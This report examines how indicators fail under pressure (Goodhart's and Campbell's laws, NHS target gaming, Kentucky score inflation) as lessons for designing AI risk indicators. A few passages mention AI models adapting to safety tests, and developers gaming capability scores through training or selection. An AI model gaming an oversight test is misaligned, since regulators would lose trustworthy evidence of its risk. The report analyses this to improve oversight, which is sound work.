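# AI risk indicators for government oversight and the problem of metric fixation

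## Indicators, targets and how they fail

Governments use numbers to track many things they cannot observe directly. A finance ministry uses the unemployment rate as a sign of how the labour market is doing, and an aviation authority collects reports of mishaps as a sign of how safe flying is. Governments now want similar numbers for artificial intelligence (AI), to warn them early if AI systems are becoming more dangerous or the companies building them are becoming careless. But the companies will care what the figures are, because a bad one can drive away customers or attract a regulator's attention, and they often hold the data behind the figures. Schools, hospitals, nuclear regulators and international bodies have worked with numbers under that kind of pressure for decades, so governments can draw on their experience.

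Four kinds of AI indicator are in use or under discussion. Incident counts tally events in which an AI system caused harm or plausibly could have. Capability tests are standard sets of tasks that measure what a model can do, including things people would rather it couldn't. Computing thresholds sort models by how much computation was used to train them, on the theory that more computation makes a model more capable and therefore riskier. Company ratings grade developers on their safety practices. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes current AI oversight as resting largely on measurement, and its main criticism is that this measurement takes place inside the competitive industry being measured.

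### Terms

An *indicator* is a number that stands for something nobody can observe directly, such as safety or risk. A *target* is a level of an indicator with a reward for reaching it or a penalty for missing it, and the *stakes* are the size of those rewards and penalties. *Gaming* means improving the reported number without improving what it stands for. *Displacement* means moving effort from unmeasured work to measured work.

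Gaming and displacement can occur together, but displacement requires less dishonesty. *Can performance measures create undesired behaviors?* (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2019) recounts a case of gaming that emerged in 2014, in which staff at American veterans' hospitals, under pressure to see patients within 14 days, had falsified records of how long patients waited. If the hospitals had instead met the target by taking doctors off follow-up visits, that would have been displacement. Their records would have been accurate, but patients who needed follow-up would have suffered.

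The historian Jerry Muller uses the term *metric fixation* in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) to mean replacing judgement with published numbers tied to rewards, and persisting when this works badly. The persistence matters to the definition because Muller does not object to measurement itself. His earlier essay *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015) grants that it is useful to know which hospitals have the most infections and which airlines run on time. Early successes like these make measurement look better than it is, because they come from the easy problems. Problems tend to arise when the activity is large and specialised, and when the people measuring it belong to a different organisation from the people doing it.

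That last condition is in tension with the complaint about AI oversight above. Muller worries that measurers are too removed from the work to understand it, whereas the concern in the essay on the measurement trap is that they are too close to it to be independent. A government regulator of AI companies faces both problems, and fixing one will often make the other worse.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks were beginning to use the money supply to guide policy. They could not control inflation directly, so each chose whichever measure of the money supply had until then moved most steadily with incomes. Goodhart did part of the groundwork in Britain. As Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, a professional memoir, a 1970 Bank paper found a fairly stable relationship between incomes, interest rates and the amount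 of money people wanted to hold. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on lending, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the money supply.

The new policy appeared in 1971. Banks, now free to compete, offered such improved rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Its relationship with them had broken down within a couple of years of being discovered, while the relationship for a narrower measure of money remained stable.

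Goodhart noticed that similar relationships broke down in most developed countries in those years, but that the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had adopted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark is easiest to find today in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the conference paper.

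*Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Critics also had a simpler explanation for the British episode, that monetary policy had been too loose. Still, many retellings omit that nobody in the story had to cheat. The Bank of England relied on a statistical regularity when it changed the rules, the banks responded sensibly to the new rules, and the regularity disappeared. Goodhart's entry adds that an authority that has set a target wants to show that it succeeded, and so may not step in when it sees the regulated party manipulating the outcome.

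The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," though many people believe Goodhart did. The sentence appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities. Strathern was drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had put it in nearly the same words a year before. Goodhart's entry credits Strathern. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still gives the law in the 1975 wording.

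It is debatable how much the difference matters. The commentary *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart could hardly have been against targets in general, given his job, and that his original technical point has since turned into an aphorism. Goodhart, however, treats Strathern's sentence as a restatement of the same idea and does not object to it. Read literally, the aphorism implies that every target becomes worthless as soon as someone sets it. The original wording is more useful to a regulator because it suggests things to check: whether there was a regularity to begin with, whether anyone has started to rely on it, and whether it still holds.

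### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, made a related argument in 1976. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for making decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first claim is about the indicator and the second is about the work it measures. Campbell illustrated both with Soviet industry. Total weight and number of items had each been a reasonable summary of what a factory produced. Once planners made weight the goal, a nail factory would make its largest nails, and once they made the number of items the goal, it would make its smallest. The figure was no longer a reasonable summary of output, and customers could not get the nails they wanted.

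Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of the better anecdotes, Chicago had elaborate safeguards for counting votes and very few for the census, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the vote count. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. If he was right, the stakes attached to a number can affect its reliability more than the safeguards do.

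*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) distinguishes the two laws by what Campbell and Goodhart each observed. Campbell saw people exploiting a measure, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail when the rules changed. Both could happen with AI. Suppose that models with high scores on some test have so far been the dangerous ones, and a regulator therefore makes a low score a condition of release. The rule gives developers a reason to disturb the link between score and danger, which they didn't have before, so the link may break as Goodhart described. If the developer's safety staff also drop their other work to manage the score, Campbell's second claim will hold too.

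Some indicators fail even when nobody reacts to them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several such failures, and a later paper by Manheim gives an example. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but among the very tallest people, the best players are probably not the tallest. An indicator that works well across the ordinary range can therefore mislead at the extreme, which is a problem when the extreme is the main concern. Manheim also describes measures that fail because the goal behind them is confused, or because people with different goals have settled on one number as a compromise. A single measure of "AI risk" could fail for these reasons, since someone who fears biased lending decisions would not choose the same indicator as someone who fears that AI will help to build weapons.

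### Why rewards pull effort away

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied a mechanism for part of the pattern that Goodhart and Campbell described. Their 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considers a worker whose tasks compete for the same time and attention, and an employer who can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measurable task increases effort on that task. But every hour spent on anything else now forgoes a bonus, so the worker shifts effort away from the tasks that the employer cannot measure. If the employer badly needs both kinds of task done, and the worker would do a fair amount of each for a flat wage, the best contract may be the flat wage. Holmström and Milgrom offer this as a reason why employers pay fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

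Suppose a developer's safety team works 100 hours a week, split evenly between a published safety test and an open-ended search for unknown faults. Assume that each kind of work is of little use without the other, so the value of the week is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, or 50 × 50 = 2,500. The company then attaches a large bonus to the test score. The team now works 120 hours, but spends 110 on the test and 10 on the search, so the value of the week is 110 × 10 = 1,100. The test score and total effort have both risen, but the value of the work has fallen by more than half.

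This result depends on multiplying the two kinds of work together. If they were added instead, 120 hours would beat 100 and the bonus would be a good idea. The case against strong rewards therefore depends on how badly the neglected task is needed. For AI safety the need is plausibly great, because much of the worry is about faults that nobody has yet written a test for.

Adding more measures is of limited help. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood conclude from the 1991 model that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will prevent serious distortion if important parts of the job go unmeasured.

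### Hood's three kinds of gaming

Christopher Hood, who co-wrote that study, has sorted the gaming of targets into three kinds. All three come from research on the Soviet planned economy, where managers worked under targets for sixty years. REF's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management*, an impact case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, credits Hood with showing that they also occur in British public services.

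*Ratchet effects* arise when planners base next year's target on this year's result. Managers hold back because doing very well this year would mean a harder target next year. Bevan and Hood cite a saying that the wise Soviet director fulfilled the plan by 105 per cent and never by 125.

*Threshold effects* arise when everyone is held to the same target. Under a ten-day limit, an office that answers letters in five days gets no credit for the extra speed and can slow to nine without penalty. Results cluster near the limit as slower offices speed up to meet it and faster ones slow down. An office with excellent results and a few bad lapses may be rated below a mediocre one that always just meets the limit.

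*Output distortion* means meeting a target at the expense of something the target doesn't cover. In the 1990s the US Passport Office set a limit on how long people should wait in line. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, the New York office turned away people without appointments at the entrance, which kept the line short.

The obvious remedies for ratchet and threshold effects work against each other. A common target removes the ratchet effect, because no one's target depends on their own past results, but it creates a threshold effect. Individual targets based on past performance weaken the threshold effect but bring back the ratchet effect.

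The amount of gaming a regulator should expect depends on organisations' motives as well as their opportunities. Bevan and Hood describe four types of organisation. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" neither advertise nor hide their failures. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the regulator's aims but will game the numbers if they have a reason and a chance. "Rational maniacs" do not share those aims and falsify data to conceal what they are doing. A target system can work if most organisations belong to the first two types and stay there. Bevan and Hood doubt that they will stay, because honest organisations see others benefit from gaming and find that they lose out by being honest.

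A met target may mean that all is well, that unmeasured work has suffered, that the organisation has met the target without serving its purpose, or that the reported number is false. These four cases look the same from outside, so a regulator who does not know how common each one is cannot interpret a met target.

### Learning and control

Bevan and Hood borrow from earlier writers who described most performance indicators as "tin openers rather than dials". One can act directly on a dial's reading, but after using a tin opener, somebody still has to look inside the tin. Using an indicator for control means treating it as a dial and attaching a consequence to its level, such as a fine or permission to release a product. Using it for learning means treating a surprising figure as a reason to investigate, with no automatic consequence. The same number can serve either purpose, so a jump in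 incidents at one AI company could lead to a penalty or to a visit from an engineer.

A company has less reason to distort a figure if the overseer uses it to learn, and some experimental evidence suggests that the framing of a goal affects honesty. The IBM Center for The Business of Government reports work by the management researcher David Welsh and colleagues in which 61 per cent of people inflated their results when they had a goal for the outcome. When the goal was to learn how to do the task, 44 per cent did, which is still a large share. This evidence is indirect because the experiment varied people's own goals, not how an overseer would use the data.

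*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues for a similar shift in AI, from oversight as control to oversight as inquiry, in which regulators keep checking whether their instruments still measure what they should. It also argues that AI is a harder case than schools or hospitals because a model can adapt to a test without any person deciding to cheat. The essay probably exaggerates how immediate this is. A model doesn't usually change during a test. It mostly adapts when developers train or select the next version with the scores in mind, though no one at the company has to intend this.

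Learning and control are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. To be effective, a regulator must sometimes act on what it learns, and a company that expects an investigation to end in a penalty will treat the figure that triggers the investigation as if it triggered the penalty itself.

### The reporting chain

Incident counts have a further weakness, even when every company acts in good faith. An event is counted only if it passes through a *reporting chain*: someone has to notice it, it has to fit the definition of an incident, and someone has to report it. The count is the number of events multiplied by the share that passes each step. The example that follows uses invented figures for two years.

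| Step | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happen | 200 | 150 |
| Someone notices | 40%, leaving 80 | 60%, leaving 90 |
| The event fits the definition | 50%, leaving 40 | 50%, leaving 45 |
| Someone reports it | 50%, leaving 20 | 90%, leaving about 40 |

The number of reports doubled while the number of events fell by a quarter, from 200 to 150, because the share of events that were noticed and reported rose from 10% in the first year to 27% in the second. Anyone who knew those two rates could calculate the number of events from the number of reports, but nobody could do so from the reports alone. A government that sets up a reporting scheme hopes people will notice and report a larger share of events, so a rising count in the early years is compatible with the scheme going well.

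Penalties can push the count in the opposite direction. Suppose that the government, alarmed by the 40 reports, announces penalties for companies with high counts. In the third year events double to 300. People still notice 60 per cent of them, or 180, but companies now read the definition narrowly and accept only a quarter of those as incidents, which leaves 45. They report 40 per cent of the 45, so the count is 18, less than half the previous year's, even though the number of events doubled. Users, journalists and outside researchers can all help with noticing, but the company largely controls the last two steps, classification and reporting, which are the ones a penalty affects. To tell such a year from a real improvement, a regulator would need its own estimate of the share of incidents that reach it. It could, for instance, examine a random sample of AI systems in use and check how many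 of the incidents it finds were already in the companies' reports.

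## Waiting-time and ambulance targets in the English health service

In the early 2000s the English health service tied managers' jobs to numbers that their own organisations reported and that hardly anyone audited. Waiting times fell a great deal, but some staff falsified records or neglected patients whom the targets did not cover. Researchers disagree about how common this was. Scotland and Wales, which had shared England's health policy until 1999, declined to adopt these penalties, so their results can be compared with England's.

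### Targets and stars

Taxes fund the National Health Service (NHS) and patients pay nothing for hospital treatment, so waiting lists ration it. In the early 1990s some people waited more than two years for a planned operation. In 2000 the government announced a maximum wait for admission to hospital that would fall in steps, from 18 months in March 2001 to 15, 12, 9 and finally 6 months at the end of 2005. It fell again to 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes.

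The ambulance target dated from 1996, and few services had met it. The government then changed the penalty for missing it. From 2001 it gave every hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) a yearly rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a few key targets, and in 2002 it extended the ratings to ambulance services. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that in the first year the health secretary called the 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital demanded changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control.

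Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of it, and called this the "audit hole" in a service that was otherwise heavily inspected. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and deliberate misreporting at three. A year earlier the National Audit Office had identified nine trusts that had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At five of the nine, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Bevan and Hood raised the possibility that central government preferred not to check the data, because finding problems would have cast doubt on its own success.

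### The comparison with Scotland

Official waits fell quickly, but they might have fallen anyway because NHS spending was rising. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) used Scotland to estimate what would have happened without the regime. Scotland also had a maximum wait, but it did not publish hospitals' results or threaten their managers. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England over the same years, so anything that affected both countries equally cancels out.

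In one data set used by Propper and colleagues, the share of people on the English waiting list who had waited more than a year fell from 6.5 per cent in 1997/98 to 2.9 per cent in 2003/04, while in Scotland it rose from 3.4 to 4.5 per cent. Adding England's fall of 3.6 percentage points to Scotland's rise of 1.1 gives an effect of 4.7 points for the English regime. This estimate is right only if the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. Propper and colleagues checked the years before the policies diverged and found no significant difference in trend.

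Their main estimates average over the four years from 2000/01 and use three data sets, which is why each effect is a range.

| Share of the list waiting more than | Fall in England relative to Scotland | Proportionate fall, at the low end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 to 9 percentage points | about 20% |
| 9 months | 4 to 7 percentage points | about 35% |
| 12 months | 3 to 5 percentage points | about 60% |

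The effect was proportionally largest for the longest waits, the ones the targets covered. Allowing for growth in staff numbers reduced the 12-month estimate by about a third.

The official English count of people waiting over a year had fallen to roughly zero by the deadline of March 2003. But when Propper and colleagues reconstructed the list from hospitals' discharge records, which nobody used to judge performance, the share waiting over a year never fell below 2.4 per cent. The figures probably differed because the official rules restarted the clock for patients who had put off an appointment and ignored any time they spent suspended from the list. Although Scotland had no penalties, its published figures were even more flattering. They left out patients with certain codes, such as "low clinical priority", who made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting in December 2002.

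The comparison cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of the threat to managers, because England introduced both together. Ambulance data help separate them, because Wales had the same eight-minute target for 2001 but no star ratings. In England, 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales continued to reach fewer than 60 per cent of the calls covered by the target within eight minutes, and its government responded by lowering the target to 65 per cent and then to 60. Within England, response times for less urgent calls hardly changed where they did not affect a service's star rating.

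Bevan and Hamblin also cite an experiment by the health researcher Judith Hibbard on hospitals in Wisconsin. Some hospitals had a quality report published, some received theirs privately, and some received none. The hospitals with public reports made significantly greater efforts to improve, although they lost no patients to their rivals. Managers whose hospitals had done badly acted because they feared for the hospital's reputation. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that measurement without any threat to reputation changes little, and that a system which gives nobody a reason to game it will probably not be taken seriously. This is a problem for using indicators only for learning. The English evidence supports their conclusion for waiting times, but it is less informative about work whose results are harder to count.

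### Ambulances just inside eight minutes

In a number of English services, charts of ambulance calls by response time had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. An ambulance's journey time depends on distance and traffic, neither of which changes abruptly at eight minutes, so the charts should have sloped down fairly smoothly past that point.

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's regulator, learned that one ambulance service was "correcting" times of more than eight minutes to bring them under. The commission then reanalysed the data for every ambulance service in England and concluded that about a third had done the same. Where it saw a break in the data at eight minutes, it fitted a trend line to the number of calls at each response time between 7:01 and 8:00. It extended the line to predict how many calls should have taken between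 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. In most of the cases it judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the 95 per cent confidence range for the prediction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the trend predicts 300 calls in the ninth minute, give or take 50, but the service recorded 120. That is about 180 fewer than expected, and a spike just before eight minutes suggests those calls were recorded there instead. If the service handled 4,000 category A calls that year, moving 180 of them under the eight-minute limit added 4.5 percentage points to its score.

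The commission estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's performance by at most 6 per cent. Reported performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999, so most of the gain remains after allowing for the manipulation.

Spikes can have innocent causes. One service had them at every whole minute because staff entered many times by hand and rounded them. The method also misses manipulation that leaves the curve smooth. If a service starts the clock late on every call, all its times get shorter together and no gap appears. A service can also change which calls count. The share of emergency calls that services put in category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, which can't reflect differences in how ill people were. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues relabelled calls as less urgent when the ambulance was going to be late, though the commission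 found hard evidence of this only once. Bevan and Hamblin consider these problems of definition more troubling than the corrected times.

Some ambulance services continued to misrecord response times after the practice was exposed. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that 6 of 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. Auditors later found that control-room staff in Wiltshire had manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The commission had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service had changed its leadership at least twice since.

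### What patients reported

Regulators also surveyed emergency department patients. According to the official figures for 2004/05, 96 per cent of patients got through the department within four hours, but only 77 per cent of those surveyed said they had. A survey like this is an *audit measure*, a second and independent measure of the same thing with little at stake for those it covers. Other public services have also used audit measures.

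Some of the 19-point gap may be due to error, since patients do not time their visits precisely and the National Audit Office had found that many departments had weak systems for recording times, some over ten years old. Such errors seem unlikely to explain all of so large a gap, though it does not mean that hospitals falsified the records of 19 per cent of patients. The survey also suggests that the service had improved, as the share of patients reporting a visit of under four hours rose from 69 to 77 per cent in two years.

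Hospitals could look better without treating people faster overall. Bevan and Hood report that some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. Another target said emergency patients should wait no more than 12 hours on a trolley for a hospital bed, and some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

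Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours. In the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, the prime minister, that many practices would no longer book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Blair appeared not to know. Refusing these bookings makes sense as a response to the target, because a patient who books a week ahead looks like one who has waited a week. But it makes the service worse for anyone who wants to plan a routine visit. Bevan and Hood rely on a newspaper report of the exchange and give no figures for how many practices refused advance bookings.

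In the most serious case they describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital falsified no records, but according to its incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays. The true number was probably higher.

### Studies that found little harm

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, tested the four-hour target for these side effects using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. They found no evidence of gaming or of displacement, which they call effort substitution, in any of the forms critics had predicted.

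*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), a second paper on planned operations, had fairly similar findings. It estimated that the English regime cut the average wait by 13 days and the longest tenth of waits by about 55 days or more. Hospitals admitted 11 per cent more patients for planned treatment than the Scottish comparison would predict, and emergency admissions did not suffer. Death rates did not rise, and they fell relative to Scotland on two of three measures. But death rates were no better or worse at hospitals under more pressure from the target, so the target may not have caused the fall.

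Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined records of 24.7 million emergency visits between 2011 and 2013. The chart of waiting times has a very large spike just before four hours, much like the ambulance chart, but they argue that it mostly reflects real decisions. Hospital admissions and treatment costs jump at the same point, which would not happen if staff had only altered the times. Many hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points and paid heavy fines that a little more falsification would have avoided. An emergency doctor can decide to admit someone at three hours and fifty minutes, but an ambulance crew in traffic can do little to arrive in 7 minutes 58 seconds instead of 8 minutes 10 seconds. A spike is therefore good evidence that people are responding to a threshold, but it is evidence of false records only if staff could not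 have produced it by changing how they work.

Some of the decisions were wasteful. Gruber and colleagues found that doctors admitted extra patients who then received hardly any treatment, apparently just to end their recorded wait, and that government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 per cent. But they also estimate that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14 per cent. The estimate depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer. They tested this on characteristics such as age and found no sign that it was wrong.

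These results conflict less with Bevan and Hood's than they seem to. Bevan and Hood collected cases that inspectors and auditors had come across, often by luck. The cases show that gaming happened, and the studies they cite found it in between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations, but this evidence cannot show how much gaming affected the average patient. The other studies estimate averages across many hospitals. If an eye clinic lets 25 people go blind, the national death rate hardly changes, and a study of emergency departments would not detect the harm. The ambulance evidence also concerns a different service, where staff could retype a time by hand.

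The disagreement is partly about what counts as gaming. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the target within the quarter if not treated. When that share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1 per cent, but suspensions from the list rose by about 2 per cent and removals by nearly 3 per cent. They call this manipulation of the list, yet conclude that it was probably not gaming in a harmful sense, because the quality of care did not fall. That conclusion is weaker than the rest of the paper because, as they concede, their measures of quality cover only patients whom hospitals treated, and someone wrongly removed from the list may never have been treated.

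The waiting-time targets probably did more good than harm for the patients they covered. There is no comparable estimate for patients outside the targets, because most of the necessary data were never collected.

### Proposals against gaming

Bevan and Hood proposed keeping targets, because the alternatives had failed in their own ways, but making the details of measurement less predictable. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what speed sets them off. Likewise, a health regulator could publish its procedures in advance but wait until afterwards to disclose everything else, including when and exactly how it measured managers' performance. Hospitals could not then cancel operations for the week being measured, because they would not know which week it was.

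They also wanted a body with the power to audit performance data routinely. At the time, the government was instead relying more on self-assessment and had transferred the job of checking data quality to a regulator with no staff inside hospitals.

Their third proposal was in-person visits, sometimes at random. Inspectors of nursing homes in America and Australia almost always get a useful tip from staff. Bevan and Hood think a visit might have exposed the problems at the children's heart unit in Bristol, which statistics alone did not. Death rates there were very high in the 1990s, and staff were distressed about it. They use the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, to show the limits of statistics. A method of monitoring deaths would have picked him out in 1988 if someone had applied it to the historical data. But if Shipman had known the method and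 its threshold, he would probably have kept his murders below it, and innocent doctors would have come under suspicion instead.

Bevan and Hamblin also suggest counting how often ambulance crews restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest. Crews could not improve this figure by altering recorded response times. If response times improve and this figure does not, someone should ask how the service achieved those times.

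### After the star ratings

The government dropped the star ratings after 2005, and the ambulance standard later changed as well. Since October 2017, according to the East of England Ambulance Service, crews must reach the most urgent calls in seven minutes on average, and nine out of ten of them within 15 minutes. Cutting ten seconds from a response improves the average equally whether the response took eight minutes or twelve, so a time of 7:59 no longer earns special credit. The 15-minute standard is still a threshold, but far fewer response times fall near 15 minutes than near eight.

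Whether ambulance services meet their target can depend on which standard is used. In May 2025 the average response time was 7 minutes 51 seconds, which missed the new seven-minute standard, but the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* records that services would have met the old 75 per cent target for the first time since June 2021. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) gives an average of 7 minutes 52 seconds for May 2026, and services have not met the seven-minute standard since April 2021.

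The government resumed public ranking in September 2025, when it began publishing quarterly league tables of NHS trusts. Much as under the star ratings, it promised more freedom to the top trusts and threatened the pay of senior managers at trusts that persistently did badly. League tables have an extra weakness because a trust's position depends on every other trust's results. A trust can drop several places without getting any worse, and small differences between trusts ranked close together may be due to chance. The designers of the star ratings had tried to avoid this kind of volatility.

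The waiting list is also in dispute again. Hospitals "validate" their lists by checking whether each patient still needs treatment and removing those who do not. Critics say that removals account for too much of the recent fall in the list, and the NHS replies that duplicates and people already treated elsewhere should not be on it. Both claims can be true. Even in the early 2000s, about 15 per cent of those who left the English list each quarter left without being admitted, and many of them had died or recovered. But people do not die or recover faster because a deadline is near, so the rise in removals that Propper and colleagues found at hospitals under pressure must have come from how managers ran their lists. Managers may have been clearing entries they should have removed earlier, or dropping people who still needed an operation. The number of removals does not show which, so someone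 independent of the hospital would have to contact a random sample of the people removed and ask whether they still needed treatment.

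## School tests and police crime records checked against a second measure

An audit measure gives an overseer a second trend to compare with the official one. Suppose pupils' scores rise on a test that determines their teachers' bonuses. If scores rise about as much on a test with no stakes, the pupils have probably learned more, but if scores rise only on the bonus test, they probably haven't. For the comparison to work, the second measure has to cover roughly the same people and skills, be precise enough to detect a real change, and give nobody a reason to distort it. The patient surveys in English emergency departments were a limited example. American schools and the police in England and Wales have had fuller audit measures for decades, and in both cases the second measure gave people good reason to distrust the official one.

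### Kentucky's two tests

In the early 1990s Kentucky began testing its pupils with the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Schools whose scores rose enough earned money for their teachers. Schools whose scores fell or repeatedly failed to rise faced sanctions, which could include a takeover of the school, according to *Kentucky's Assessment Program* by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing. When a computer error made some schools' scores too low, the state had to pay rewards to additional schools, and it ended its contract with the company responsible.

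Some Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that tracks achievement across the United States. NAEP does not report results for individual schools, so no school gains or loses anything from how its pupils score.

RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by the education researchers Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of the improvement on the state test was real. Koretz thought that scores on the state test and NAEP should have moved more or less together. But fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 while falling slightly on NAEP, Education Week (2008) reports. Koretz concluded that "the gains in the state test were bogus". The contrast was milder in Texas in the 1990s, where minority pupils made large gains on the state's high-stakes test and much smaller ones on NAEP.

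Researchers call this *score inflation*, a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in learning. Koretz argued in Education Week that scores can inflate even when every question tests something worth knowing, as long as teachers can predict roughly what will come up and neglect other material that matters. Suppose a reading course covers 100 skills but the test repeatedly covers the same 20. At first, pupils have mastered half of the tested skills and half of the rest, so they score 50 per cent. Teachers then concentrate on the 20, and pupils master 16 of those but only 32 of the other 80. The score rises to 80 per cent, although the number of skills pupils have mastered falls from 50 to 48. A second test that covered all 100 skills would show the slight decline.

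Kentucky's teachers largely agreed with this diagnosis. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed them for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers reported both broad changes in teaching and focused test preparation, but they attributed the initial gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. Two years later, reviewers working for the state wrote in a draft obtained by Education Week (1998) that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" based on the test as it stood.

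Kentucky's fourth-grade NAEP reading scores were significantly higher in 1998 than in either 1992 or 1994, an improvement that Hoff and Manzo (1999) report in only two other states. This doesn't support the gains claimed for 1992 to 1994, but it suggests that reading in Kentucky did eventually improve.

Critics then asked whether Kentucky had excluded too many pupils with disabilities from the 1998 test. If weak readers stay out of the sample, the average rises without anyone reading better. The federal government had the question studied, and *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading* (Wise, 1999) examined how exclusions had affected the gains. According to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999), the study compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken Kentucky's own reading test. Although NAEP results had earlier discredited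 the gains on that state test, its data helped confirm that the NAEP gains were as large as first reported.

### How NAEP protects itself

Teachers can do little to prepare pupils for NAEP. According to *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), it tests about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in each state, spread over about 100 schools. That is fewer than 20 pupils per school on average. The pool of questions is also much larger than one pupil could answer, so each pupil gets only part of it, and statisticians combine the answers to estimate how the state's pupils would have done on the full set. A teacher who saw one pupil's questions would learn little about the rest. NAEP publishes results for states and some large urban districts, so an individual teacher has almost no reason to prepare pupils for it.

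The test also changes little over time, whereas states often replace their tests or move their pass marks. Between 2009 and 2024, such changes ruled out more than a third of the two-year comparisons that Reardon and colleagues might otherwise have made.

Even so, NAEP carries some stakes for state governments. The Kentucky Department of Education's press release *Kentucky sees gain in 4th-grade math scores* (2025) points out how few other states improved. A state cannot easily coach its pupils for NAEP, but it can influence which of them take it, as the dispute over exclusions showed.

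State tests still show faster progress than NAEP. For 2009 to 2024, reardon and colleagues put the average gap at about 0.05 standard deviations every two years (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread). A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle to about the 52nd percentile. Two earlier studies they cite, one of four states in the 1990s and one of 26 states in 2003–05, found a gap of 0.08. Some of the gap may not be inflation, because state tests cover different material from NAEP and pupils may have improved more at that material.

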